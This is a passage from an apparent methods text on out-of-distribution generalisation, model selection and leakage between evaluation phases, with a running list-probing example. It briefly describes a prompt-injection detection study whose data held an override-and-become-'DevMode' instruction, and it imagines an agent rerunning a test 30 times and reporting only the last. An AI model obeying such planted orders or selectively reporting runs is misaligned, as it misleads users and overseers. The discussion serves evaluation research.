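*Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding* (Porjazovski, Moisio and Kurimo, 2024) treats generalization to new lengths and to new vocabulary as separate abilities. It does not test length, and its "out-of-vocabulary" test withholds types of request rather than individual words, but two of its controls are also useful for lists.

In their main task, a model hears a spoken request and identifies its general scenario, such as "play" or "transport". For the harder condition, they removed from the training data every type of request that appears in the test set. For example, the model might learn "play" from a request to launch a game and then be tested on a request for the next episode of a podcast. For the control, they replaced half of the training examples with requests of the types in the test set, keeping the scenario proportions the same.

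Both versions of the model were tested on the same items, so a harder test cannot explain why the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, was 85.6 with familiar types of request and 52.7 with unfamiliar ones. The running example instead keeps the direction fixed and changes the test items. To add a similar control, the researcher could use some of the TEST lists to fit a second direction at the chosen layer, then compare both directions on the remaining TEST lists at the chosen strength. This would remove any difference in difficulty between noun pools, but it would compare two directions instead of testing one under two conditions.

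In another test, Porjazovski and colleagues trained a model only on headset recordings, then tested the same model on headset recordings and on recordings from other microphones. It scored 85.4 on the headset recordings and 69.9 on the others. Both test sets had the same speakers, so differences between speakers can't explain the drop. Using the same nouns in short and long lists similarly rules out the choice of nouns as an explanation for a lower score on long lists.

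In the same study, a training method that uses only the examples with the largest errors in each batch raised the score from 82.6 to 87.4 when the test contained new combinations of requests, but lowered it from 69.9 to 63.7 with other microphones. If the study had used only one of these tests, its conclusion about the method would have depended on which one.

### Does one shifted test predict another?

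Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* with eight language models from three families. They fine-tuned each model on one of two data sets, MNLI or SNLI, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on the other data set and six more. In the main comparison, they used only 128 training examples and repeated each training run three times.

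A model that does well on its own kind of data will often do well elsewhere too, so the scores on two shifted test sets may rise together for that reason alone. To remove this effect, the researchers recorded all the scores at many points during training. For each shifted test set, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from the score on the original kind of data, then calculated

residual = actual shifted score − predicted shifted score

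They then correlated the residuals of each pair of test sets. A positive correlation means that a model that does better than expected on one test set tends to do so on the other.

The correlations followed no general pattern. For the test sets RTE and PAWS, the correlation was +0.56 in SmolLM 3B and −0.99 in OLMo2 7B after training on MNLI, and +0.61 and −0.58 after training on SNLI. Larger models did not have consistently stronger correlations. SmolLM, the newest family in the study, had higher average correlations than the small OPT model Boglioni and colleagues compared it with.

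Scores from neighbouring points in a training run are not independent, so a single coefficient such as −0.99 may be unstable. But the accuracies alone show that relying on one out-of-distribution test set is risky. After training on SNLI, the same version of OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where chance is 50%. Every model did poorly on at least one test set, although each test set had at least one model that did well on it.

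Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) found a similar problem in an older study, *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, which compared six modelling approaches on 18 tests of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The tests ranked the approaches differently, although all were meant to measure the same ability. A shared data source predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared definition of compositionality did. The choice of words could also strongly affect the conclusions.

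These studies concern whole models, so they do not show how often the results for a frozen direction disagree across shifts, but they give the researcher a reason to name the shift in her claim. A good score on lists of 8 to 12 nouns supports a claim about lists of that length, not about a new template or lists separated by semicolons. To include those cases, she needs a separate test for each. She should also report each score separately, since scores of 90% and 50% have the same average as two scores of 70%.

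### May shifted data guide choices?

A setting chosen on short lists can fail on long ones, as the probe for the price task failed after the change of currency. The researcher may therefore want to use long lists in SELECT. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, discussed this choice for image classifiers and introduced the DomainBed benchmark. Each data set contains several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, and the classifier must work in a domain absent from training. The study compared three selection rules.

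With training-domain validation, a researcher holds out some items from each training domain and chooses the setting that scores best on them. SELECT in the running example follows this rule, except that it also changes the nouns.

In leave-one-domain-out validation, the researcher leaves out one training domain at a time, fits each setting on the others and scores it on the one left out. She then chooses the setting with the best average score and refits it on all the training domains. In the running example, each list length could be a domain. She would compute directions from FIT lists of 4 and 5 nouns and score them on SELECT lists of 6, then repeat this with length 5 left out, and again with length 4 left out. This takes 300 scorings instead of 100. It favours settings that tolerate a small change in length, and it uses no long lists, but it can't guarantee that the chosen setting will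 tolerate lists of 12.

Under the third rule, test-domain validation, researchers choose the setting by its score on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also call this oracle selection, because a researcher facing a new domain would not have such data. To limit the advantage, DomainBed lets researchers check each setting's test-domain score only once, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked researchers who choose settings this way to say so clearly.

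*HAROOD* applies the first and third rules to 16 methods on six sensor data sets, with shifts between people, sensor positions, data sets and periods of time. No method was best in all of these conditions, so a researcher can't avoid the selection problem by always using the same method. DomainBed led to a similar conclusion for images, where ordinary training often did as well as methods designed for new domains.

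### When a gain belongs to one data set

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how misleading a score can be when fitting and testing use the same shifted source. They studied detectors that flag images unlike anything an image classifier was trained on. Researchers often fit such a detector on one part of a data set of unfamiliar images and test it on another. The detector then cannot succeed by memorising particular images, but it may still learn to recognise that data set instead of unfamiliar images in general.

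Lee and Kang compared this practice with a stricter test. They fitted each detector on several data sets of unfamiliar images, then tested it on another that was not used for fitting. Both tests used the same familiar images and the same test items. The difference between the two scores, which they call inflation, therefore measures how much a detector gains when the data set used to test it is also used to fit it. The table gives average AUROC, multiplied by 100, for 11 classifiers trained on ImageNet and 6 trained on CIFAR-100.

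| What the researchers fit or choose | ImageNet, same data set | ImageNet, new data set | CIFAR-100, same data set | CIFAR-100, new data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all of the classifier's features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

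In the usual test on ImageNet, a detector with fitted weights for all features beats one with nothing to fit by 9.78 points, but with a new data set the gain is only 2.52 points. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14.

Inflation depended more on whether the detector could identify which known class an image resembled than on how many parameters it had. When Lee and Kang increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 without changing the 13 measures that the detector received, inflation on ImageNet rose by only 1.61 points. In another comparison, the detector received 13 numbers, each a weighted sum of the image's distances from the known classes. Inflation on ImageNet was 11.45 points when the distances were in their original class order, but 2.27 points when they were first sorted by size, which hides the classes.

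A formula explains the inflation for detectors with linear weights. Imagine an arrow from the average familiar image to the average image in the test data set, and another from the average familiar image to the average of the other unfamiliar data sets. Then

inflation = length of the first arrow × (1 − cosine of the angle between the arrows)

If both arrows point the same way, the cosine is 1 and there is no inflation. The formula measures separation on a scale that, unlike AUROC, has no upper limit. For the 13 summary measures, the average length was 1.61 and the average cosine 0.891, which gives a predicted inflation of about 0.18. For 13 random combinations of the classifier's features, the averages were 0.55 and 0.403, which gives about 0.33. The prediction was higher for the random combinations, even though their arrows were much shorter, because their directions matched those of the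 other data sets less closely. Across 274 combinations of inputs and classifiers on ImageNet, predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.973.

Choosing one constant on a separate validation data set produced almost no inflation (−0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100). Lee and Kang consider this practice sound. But there was also little to gain, since the scores of 89.40 and 80.74 were close to those of the detector with nothing to fit. This result is weak evidence that a researcher could safely choose among 100 settings with 20 directions.

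In the running example, the warning applies most clearly to randomly splitting the long lists. If the researcher fitted a direction on one half and tested it on the other, both halves would share nouns, template and lengths, and a good score could depend on any of these. Separate noun pools would remove the dependence on nouns, but only a test with other lengths or templates could detect dependence on length or template.

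### Separate validation and test sets for the shift

Researchers can use out-of-distribution data to choose a setting without using the final test items. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* does this when fitting a formula that reconstructs a model's activations by combining a vector for each word with a vector for its position. Some word-position pairs never occur in the fitting data, and the study uses part of these to choose a setting and the rest for testing. In the experiments with letters, for example, it uses the unseen pairs that involve B and E to choose the setting and those that involve A, C, D and F for the test.

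The setting is the weight of a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. Without the penalty, the formula can store a separate vector for every pair in the fitting data. This may work well for those pairs, but it gives no way to construct a vector for a new pair. Validation on familiar pairs might not reveal this problem, so the new pairs provide information that ordinary validation data lack.

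For the activations of three language models at a closing full stop, accuracy on validation examples with five new pairs rose from 0% without the penalty to between 86% and 90% with the best weight. For arithmetic in a fourth model, accuracy on examples with two new pairs rose from 8% to 43%. These scores are slightly too favourable because the study used them to help choose the weight, but it then measured performance on the reserved test pairs. There, the formula clearly beat a strong chance baseline for nearly all models and tasks, though arithmetic was among the exceptions.

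For sentences, the study had no separate validation pairs and reused the weight chosen on lists. The sentence test is therefore stricter in one respect, because the weight had to work on a kind of text that was not used to choose it. The list test supports a narrower claim, that a formula tuned on some new pairs also works on others. All the lists in that test had five words, so it provides no evidence about longer lists.

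### What each selection policy allows the researcher to claim

In the running example, the equivalent would be to choose among the 100 settings using lists of 8 to 12 nouns from one pool, then test the best one on lists of the same lengths from another. Splitting the 480 nouns into five pools instead of four would leave 96 in each. The researcher could then claim that the direction works with new nouns after tuning at those lengths, but no longer that it works at lengths that played no part in its development. To test that, she would need still longer lists, for example with 16 to 20 nouns.

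| Lists used to choose the setting | Lists used for the final score | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 nouns | 8–12 new nouns | The direction works on longer lists without any tuning on them |
| 4, 5 and 6 nouns, leaving out one length at a time when fitting | 8–12 new nouns | The same, for a setting chosen to tolerate small changes in length |
| 8–12 nouns | 8–12 nouns from another pool | The direction works on long lists after tuning at those lengths |
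| 8–12 nouns | 16–20 nouns from another pool | A direction tuned on long lists works on still longer ones |
| 8–12 nouns | The same lists | At least one of the 100 settings scored this well on these lists |

The policy in the last row gives an inflated score, since the best of 100 settings usually owes part of its score to luck, but it can help explain a failure. Suppose the frozen setting scores 50% in the OOD phase. After recording that result, the researcher scores the other 99 settings on the same lists. If none exceeds 55%, a better choice of layer or strength would hardly have helped, and the problem lies in the directions or the model. If another setting reaches 80%, choosing the setting on short lists may have caused the failure. She can't report the 80% as the direction's performance on long lists until she has tested that setting on a new pool of nouns.

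## How does information leak between phases?

Information leaks when a later phase influences fitting or selection, or when overlap with an earlier phase lets a component solve an item without using the ability being tested. Using different nouns in each phase prevents one kind of overlap, but information can still leak through the template, data processing, the researcher's decisions or the model's pretraining.

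Whether an overlap between phases is a leak depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count dependence between training and test items as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. For instance, all four phases of the running example share a template. This would be a leak if the claim were that the direction works with any wording, but not if the claim is only that it works with new nouns in that template.

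### A problem in many fields

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. They sorted the errors into eight types, from having no test set to testing on a different population from the one the claim is about. The total isn't an error rate, because they looked for papers that reported problems. They consider the total a lower bound, partly because most of those papers had checked only the studies' text, not their code.

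They also reexamined research on predicting civil wars. Every paper in their review that claimed complex machine learning models outperformed logistic regression, a much older method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

By May 2024, the running list *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, by the same researchers, suggests that this is a vast underestimate, since systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the sampled studies. Errors can go unnoticed for years. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* had over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leak. A 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, *Bridging Discovery and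 Treatment*, still describes leakage as a recurring problem whose causes include selecting measurements too early and tuning on test results.

### Repeated items and shared answers

The simplest leak is an item that occurs in both FIT and TEST. If the researcher drew 1,000 random lists of five nouns for each phase from the same 120 nouns, she could expect only about 0.00004 lists to occur in both. Repeats are much more likely if she writes the lists by hand or asks a language model for them. She may also get near-duplicates, such as two lists that are identical except that one has "plum" and the other "plums".

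Random drawing can also fail to keep sets apart. A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and resetting the seed makes it draw the same numbers again. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this error in delphi, a public tool for describing the features of sparse autoencoders. One language model writes a description of a feature from example texts, and another uses the description to judge test texts. Because delphi drew both sets of texts with the same reset seed, 10 of the 50 test texts for every feature had also gone to the model that wrote the description. The paper doesn't measure how much this raised the scores.

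Even when no items repeat, the same words may be correct answers in both phases. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2021), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured the overlap of questions and answers between training and test data in three benchmarks of factual questions. A test question had answer overlap if one of its accepted answers was also an accepted answer in the training data. It had question overlap if a training question paraphrased it and had the same answer. The table gives the percentages of test questions with each kind of overlap, as reprinted in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

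| Kind of overlap | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased question | 27.5 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Shared answer | 57.9 | 63.6 | 71.7 |

TriviaQA accepts an average of 13.7 answers per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions and 2.4 for WebQuestions, so some of its higher answer overlap is expected. Lewis and colleagues also found that simple nearest-neighbour models, which look for the most similar training question, outperformed a BART language model answering without access to documents. Because models can score this well by matching training questions, these benchmarks are a poor test of whether a model can answer new ones.

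Answer overlap alone is weaker evidence of a problem, because the same answer can be right for unrelated questions. Liu, Lewis and colleagues therefore divided test questions into those that overlap with the training set, those that require new combinations and those about new entities in a follow-up study, *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*.

### How much can overlap raise a score?

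Suppose 24 of the 120 TEST nouns are also in the FIT pool by mistake. If every noun is the answer equally often, 20% of TEST items reuse an answer word from FIT. A component that scores 95% on those items and 60% on the clean ones gets

reported score = 0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 60 = 67%

This overstates its performance on new words by 7 points, the overlapping share times the difference between the two scores. The overlap can also reverse a comparison. A second component that scores 64% on both kinds of item would look 3 points worse than the first, although it is 4 points better on new words.

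The clean items give a fairer score, but memory may not explain the whole 35-point gap, because the shared nouns may also be easier. To find out, the researcher can refit the component without the 24 shared nouns and score it on the same TEST items. Any gap that remains can't come from having those nouns in FIT.

Shared answer words can also lower a score, so a low score doesn't prove that the phases have separate vocabularies. Imam (2026), in *Zuse*, trained models to choose among fixed options after reading a document. Adding one set of training data with topic labels reduced accuracy on a separate topic test from 87.6% to 77.3%. The new data gave two of the test's label words narrower meanings, and the model then predicted one of those categories 2.4 times as often as it occurred. Imam compares single training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

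### Templates and variants

New nouns cannot prevent leaks through the template, because every phase uses the same template. Suppose the script puts "and" before the last noun only when the question concerns the third item. A probe for the question could then score perfectly in all four phases by detecting "and".

A text comparison can easily miss a shared template. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to detect malicious instructions hidden in documents. One language model generated both the training and the test data, so Rai checked them for overlap. In the malicious test texts, 79.9% of the four-word sequences did not occur in the malicious training texts. Rai also compared each test text with its closest training text using Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number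 of different sequences in the two together. The highest value was 0.39, below Rai's near-duplicate threshold of 0.5.

But the attacks reused the same wording. In the most similar pair, one text was a paper's abstract and the other was a list of symptoms, but both contained an order to override previous instructions and become "DevMode".

Two texts can share the words that determine the answer and still have a low similarity score, because those words make up a small part of each text. A text of 100 words has 97 four-word sequences, and a ten-word attack accounts for 7 of them. If two such texts share only the attack, their similarity is 7 / (97 + 97 − 7), or about 0.04.

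Rai's detector detected 99.4% of the attacks in the test set. On 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one document and malicious in another, it classified both correctly in only 75% of cases. These pairs are a better test of whether the detector uses context, because recognising a familiar sentence is not enough to solve them. The detector caught only 0.7% of the attacks in an outside benchmark, but those attacks were false statements rather than instructions, so this result doesn't show how much it depended on the shared wording.

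Chen found test items whose format almost gives away the answer. The items came from 500 features of a small language model. Each was a short text with some tokens marked, and a language model had to judge whether the marked tokens matched the description of a feature. In 91.3% of the texts where the feature was active, the pipeline had cropped the text so that the strongest response was exactly in the centre. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked gave an average accuracy of 97.9% across matching and non-matching items, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

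The stored data did not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. When Chen assumed random marks in the non-matching texts instead, the rule still reached 88.0%. The language models rarely made the same mistake on the few items the rule got wrong. So the items can be solved without the descriptions, but there is little evidence that the language models solved them that way.

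When training and test items are built the same way, items meant to be harder can turn out easier. Imam tried to train a model to ignore instructions planted in documents, but every planted instruction named a wrong option, so the model could rule that option out. Its accuracy was 75.6% on clean documents and 81.7% on documents with planted instructions. In a later run, Imam let some of the training instructions name the correct option, and accuracy with planted instructions fell to 71.9%, below the 75.5% on clean documents. An unexpected improvement on harder items is a reason to look for a leak.

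Information can also leak between variants of one item. A researcher who asks about the second and third nouns of the same list should keep both questions in one phase. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a medical study that makes a claim about new patients but tests on new images from patients who were already in the training data. Rai avoided this problem by keeping all the paired sentences in the test set.

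Separate noun pools keep all reordered versions of a list in one phase, but a version with different nouns can still appear in another. Suppose the researcher makes each TEST list by replacing the nouns of a FIT list with others from the same categories, such as "plum" with "pear" and "anchor" with "hammer". The two lists share no nouns, but they have the same length, question and order of categories. A component that had memorised these patterns could still use them on the TEST list. Resetting the seed can have a similar effect if each pool lists its nouns in order of category.

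### Processing the phases together

Researchers often normalise activations, for example by subtracting an average. Suppose a probe uses one activation to distinguish questions about early items from questions about late ones. In short lists, the activation is 2 for early items and 4 for late ones, so the probe predicts "late" when the activation is above 3. In long lists, the values are 4 and 6, so the frozen probe predicts "late" every time and scores 50%.

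If the researcher subtracts each phase's own average before using the probe, the values are −1 and 1 in every phase. The OOD score rises to 100%, although she has used none of the OOD answers, because subtracting the long lists' average removes the shift she wanted to test. Subtracting one average calculated from all four phases would do no harm in this example, because the probe's threshold would move by the same amount as the activations. With more complicated methods, it is safer to compute the average on FIT and subtract it in every phase.

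Filtering words on all phases together can be more harmful. Imagine that she tests the unchanged model on all 480 nouns and drops the 60 that cause the most errors before dividing the rest into pools. If the direction succeeds with 90% of the remaining nouns but would succeed with only 30% of those she dropped, its true success rate on the original nouns is

(420 × 90 + 60 × 30) / 480 = 82.5%

TEST would show about 90%, even with completely separate pools. Kapoor and Narayanan describe an autism prediction study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Filtering by frequency or token count is less risky because it uses no scores, but the claim should then be limited to nouns that pass the filter.

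Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against copying rare items to balance a data set before dividing it, because copies of the same item can end up on both sides of the split. A researcher can measure the effect of such a mistake by deliberately repeating it. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* did this for five publications on judging the quality of images and videos. Correct implementations performed far worse than the publications claimed, and adding the suspected leaks reproduced the published scores for four of the five.

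### Decisions that depend on test scores

A test set can influence a component even if none of its items are used for fitting. Suppose the researcher trains a probe for 50 rounds and keeps the version from the round with the highest TEST score. This is called early stopping, and it turns TEST into a second SELECT phase with 50 settings, even when the phases use separate noun pools.

File names don't always show whether data has leaked between phases. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system that puts the information in a language model's activations into words. In the first training stage, the researchers set aside 5% of 469,309 records. The code calls these records "test", but the researchers used them to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. The paper explains this and correctly treats them as validation data. The second stage had a separate test set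 that wasn't used in training, so the misleading name alone is no reason to doubt the final scores.

In a more serious case, Imam's largest model scored 87.5% on the main test set, 11 sources excluded from training. But Imam had also used those sources to select models, diagnose errors and plan later training runs, which included deciding to remove one set of training data. He therefore calls the 87.5% a development result and proposes a new test set that he would score only once.

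Imam scored five versions of the largest model on a separate English test of 764 items and recorded the results alongside decisions about which version to release. He says he cannot claim the scores were independent of the selection. The five scores were between 85.9% and 86.6%, so choosing among these versions could have raised the reported result by at most 0.7 points. The released model scored 86.0%, near the bottom of that range. This choice probably did little harm, but the range doesn't show how the scores affected Imam's other decisions.

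Trying again after seeing a TEST score leaks information, even if nobody intends to use the score for selection. A researcher who is disappointed by the score may find a reason to change the template or discard some garbled answers, which she probably wouldn't look for if the score were good. An automated agent that can rewrite the template and rerun TEST can repeat this much faster. It might try 30 wordings overnight and report only the last.

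### Test items in the pretraining data

Pretraining causes a leak if the model has trained on the TEST items together with their answers. Knowing the nouns from pretraining is not a leak if the claim concerns familiar words. A model is very unlikely to have trained on new random lists, but if the researcher publishes them, a newer model used to repeat the study may have.

Answers memorised during pretraining can raise or lower scores in an intervention study. They can make the unchanged model look better when the researcher asks it directly for the third item. But when she adds the direction, a memorised answer to the original question would count as a failure, which could make the direction look less effective than it is.

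Chen had to consider this problem when testing Jev, a commercial model whose training data are secret. Jev predicted the activations of 400 neurons from written descriptions. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the true values, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. The neurons' data had been public since 2023, so Chen could not rule out that Jev had been trained on them.

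Chen therefore also computed new activations for features of another model. Jev's average correlation on these was 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The activations had not been public before, so Jev could not have memorised them. But Jev may have seen the texts before, because they came from an existing collection of web pages.

### Checks and what they miss

No single check covers all of these paths. The table pairs each path with a check that suits it.

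| Path | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Compare all texts exactly, then by shared word sequences | Paraphrases, and short passages that determine the answer |
| Shared answer words | Score items separately if FIT contains the answer or a word from its group | Related words in different groups, such as "violin" and "cello" |
| Shared template | Replace every noun with the same placeholder and see whether a classifier can still predict the answer | Cues that depend on the nouns and the template together |
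| Joint processing | Recompute averages and filters on FIT alone | Filtering that someone did before the study began |
| Variants in different phases | Record the original of each item and keep its variants together | Variants that nobody recorded |
| Early stopping or design | Find every place where the code reads TEST | Copies of TEST under other names, and decisions made outside the code |
| Repeated attempts | Compare the number of scoring runs with the plan | Runs outside the log |
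| Pretraining | Score freshly generated items | Familiar material that the new items reuse |

Exact comparison is easy to automate, but it has to compare the items themselves. Imam compared the names of the sources in the final training list with those in the main test set and found no matches. He did not compare the texts for that list, so he could have missed a passage shared by two sources. Fuzzy matching finds more copies but requires a threshold, and no threshold separates all paraphrases from items that are only similar. Lewis and colleagues had three experts examine similar questions by hand because automatic rules could miss duplicates or report false ones.

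A baseline that uses only the words can reveal problems that matching does not. The researcher gives a classifier the nouns of each five-noun list in alphabetical order, without the template or any activations, and has it predict which one was third. If the nouns were placed at random, it should be right about 20% of the time. A higher score in TEST would mean that something about the nouns predicts their position, for example that instruments tend to come third. This baseline cannot detect a cue in the template or a setting chosen by its TEST score.

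The same idea works with other kinds of input. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested a version of its trained system without the activations it was supposed to describe. This version still did much better than an untrained one on questions about general properties such as topic or sentiment, so training on such questions accounts for part of the success. It remained much weaker at recovering specific facts. In Chen's study, a small model trained without any descriptions scored 0.438, which is 83% of the 0.526 that the same kind of model scored with them.

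A researcher can test the whole procedure by randomly shuffling the labels among the lists in every phase, then repeating the fitting, selection and testing. The TEST score should be close to chance. If it is repeatedly higher, information about the TEST labels has probably reached an earlier step, for instance because the code chooses the best of 100 settings on TEST. But shuffling also breaks the connection between the answer and any cue in the template, so the score would fall to chance even if the original component depended entirely on such a cue.

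Shuffled descriptions, like those Chen gave to Jev, show whether a model uses the description it receives, but not whether that description was written with knowledge of the test items. Such knowledge would itself help the description beat a shuffled one.

Finally, once all her decisions are final, the researcher can generate new items and score the component again. This is the most useful check for repeated items, overfitted decisions and memorised answers, provided that the new nouns are about as difficult as the old ones. If she uses the same script, though, any cue in its template will also be in the new items. A colleague who has not seen that script could write another from a description of the task. A much lower score on the colleague's items would suggest that the component depended on something in the original script, although the new wording could also be harder for the model.

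## How do researchers keep the phases closed?

Researchers can open a phase too early without meaning to, for example by rerunning a script or dropping a few awkward items. To guard against this, they write down each decision before they see the data that could influence it, and store the record so that any later change would show. In the running example, they start doing this before the model processes any lists.

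### Assigning the items

After matching the nouns for frequency, category and token count, the researcher can assign them to phases with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but a small change in the text gives an entirely different one. She sorts each cell of 24 matched nouns by code and puts the first six in FIT, the next six in SELECT, and so on. This mixes the nouns about as well as a random draw, and anyone can repeat it exactly.

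She then writes a manifest, a file that lists every item with its phase, nouns, question and correct answer, along with the exact versions of the model, tokenizer and code. She computes a hash of the manifest, a short string determined by the file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. If someone later moves a noun from TEST to FIT, the manifest's hash will no longer match the original, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

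A hash protects only the files it covers. *ObserverBench* describes a measurement whose sealed record omitted the file that identifies the attention heads. The researchers set the results aside unread, added the file to the record and repeated the measurement for 148 combinations of heads. The new results matched the old ones byte for byte, so the omission had not affected them.

### Fixing the decision rule

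The researcher's plan lists the 100 settings, the score that decides between them and a way to break ties. It also fixes what she will conclude from each possible TEST result. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* did this with a table that covers every outcome, where the first matching row gives the verdict. A similar table for the running example, with invented thresholds, could use the difference between the success rate of her direction and that of random directions of the same length.

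| Result in TEST | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The unchanged model answers fewer than 90% of direct questions correctly | No verdict on the direction |
| The difference is at least 10 points, and its 95% interval is above 0 | The direction works with new nouns |
| The whole interval is below 10 points | No useful effect |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

A difference of 8 points with an interval from 2 to 14 is inconclusive under this rule. Without the table, she might have called it a success because the interval excludes zero. A difference of 12 points with an interval from 1 to 23 passes, although the true difference could be well below 10. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* states that a pass under its own rule likewise shows that the improvement is positive, but not that it reaches the stated minimum.

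The plan should also cover what happens if no setting passes SELECT. Suppose it requires a setting to succeed on at least 60% of the SELECT lists, and the best one reaches only 52%. If the researcher scores that setting in TEST anyway, the score is still a fair estimate, because she fixed the setting beforehand. But the direction has failed her rule, and she has to report that failure beside the TEST score.

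### Opening the phases in order

After FIT, she saves the 20 directions and their hash. The SELECT script checks the hash before it starts, and the TEST script checks the chosen setting in the same way. She can score TEST and the OOD phase in one run, so neither result can affect how she measures the other.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* describes a strict script of this kind. Before reading any test data, the program verified the hashes of the protocol, the manifest, the code and the frozen choices, then created a marker file with a command that fails if the file already exists. When the researcher started the program a second time by mistake, the existing marker kept it from running.

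The refused attempt still overwrote the log of the successful run, which the paper lists among its deviations from the plan. Another deviation was a failed numerical check on one of the out-of-distribution benchmarks, where two ways of computing the same scores differed by 0.000117, above the limit of 0.0001. The researchers recorded the failure instead of raising the limit, so readers can judge whether the exception matters. They then repeated the comparison at higher precision on the ten worst questions, and the differences almost vanished.

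A marker file prevents accidents, but a researcher who controls the computer can delete it. Protection is stronger if someone else holds the labels. In the public safety tasks of *ObserverBench*, people who submit a method receive the test questions without the labels. The evaluator keeps the labels and links them to the questions by a hash.

### What a private commit proves

Researchers often store their plans as commits, saved snapshots in a version-control system such as Git. Each commit has an identifier computed from the files and from the previous commit, so changing an old plan changes every later identifier. But the dates come from the researchers' own computers, and they can rebuild the whole history before publishing it. A private commit therefore proves little to someone who doesn't trust the researchers, unless that person saw the identifier earlier.

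A private commit is still useful to an honest researcher, who may not remember months later whether she chose a threshold before or after seeing the scores. *ObserverBench* used private commits and states that they record the order of data access but are not independent preregistration. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* calls its studies preregistered, but its protocols and their hashes are in the project's own repository, and it names no outside registry.

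In public preregistration, a researcher deposits her plan with an independent service, such as the Open Science Framework, before she collects the results. The service records a date she can't alter, and others can look for plans that never led to a publication. Without a public record, she could write ten plans and later show only the one that worked.

If a researcher doesn't want to reveal the items, for instance to keep them out of future models' training data, she can publish the plan with only the hash of the manifest. Once she releases the manifest, anyone can check it against the hash. Neither method proves that she hadn't run the experiment before registering it, and a vague plan leaves room for choices however early she files it.

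### Six banks of prompts

One experiment in *ObserverBench* looks for the attention heads that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model uses for copying. A prompt contains pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green" and later repeats "B", and the model should then continue with "blue". For the first run, the plan required the model to rank the right word above the other two in 95% of prompts. It did so in 92.97%, and the study stopped before computing any results about attention or interventions.

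The second run kept the 95% threshold but admitted only eligible prompts, on which the model already preferred the right word by a clear margin. The margin uses logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities:

margin = logit of the right word − ln(average of e^logit over the two wrong words)

A prompt is eligible only if its margin is at least ln 4. This means the right word is at least four times as probable as the average wrong word, so it has at least two-thirds of the three words' combined probability. The model is right on every eligible prompt by definition, so the 95% threshold no longer excludes anything.

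The researchers changed the rule because the first run had failed, but they had not yet seen what any head does, so they could not have chosen the new rule to favour particular heads. They also wrote 3,072 new prompts and assigned them to separate banks before scoring any. The eligibility and coverage checks passed 2,612 of these (85%). The researchers then took 1,536 of the passing prompts in hash order, so that a prompt with a larger margin had no better chance of inclusion.

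| Bank | Use | Closest phase in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Compute each head's average output, which replaces its real output when the study switches it off | FIT |
| Discovery | Rank 784 heads by how much they attend to the right word, and keep 32 | SELECT |
| Head fitting | Switch off the 32 heads one at a time, and keep eight | SELECT |
| Confirmation | Compare the eight heads with eight similar heads | TEST |
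| Calibration | Measure 128 combinations of the eight heads, and fit formulas that predict their effects | FIT |
| Final testing | Check the predictions on the other 128 combinations | TEST |

On the 256 confirmation prompts, switching off the eight heads lowered the margin by 3.454 on average, compared with 0.170 for the control heads. That drop of 3.454 divides the right word's advantage over the average wrong word by about 32. The study took the controls from the same layers and matched them on attention and output size without looking at their effects.

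The study moved on to combinations only after this result. A formula that added up the effects of single heads had an average prediction error of 0.121, while one that also allowed for interactions between pairs had an average error of 0.040. Both the prompts and the combinations were new, so neither formula could have succeeded by storing the calibration results.

### What eligibility does to the claim

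Filtering by eligibility makes an intervention easier to interpret, since switching off a head reveals little about a task the model can't do. But the results describe only the prompts that pass the filter. On the unfiltered prompts in *ObserverBench*, the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary was the right word only 24.45% of the time. It could usually distinguish "blue" from "red" and "green", but its top choice was often some fourth word. The experiment therefore identifies heads that help the model distinguish the three listed words when it already does so clearly, but doesn't explain how the model completes such prompts in general.

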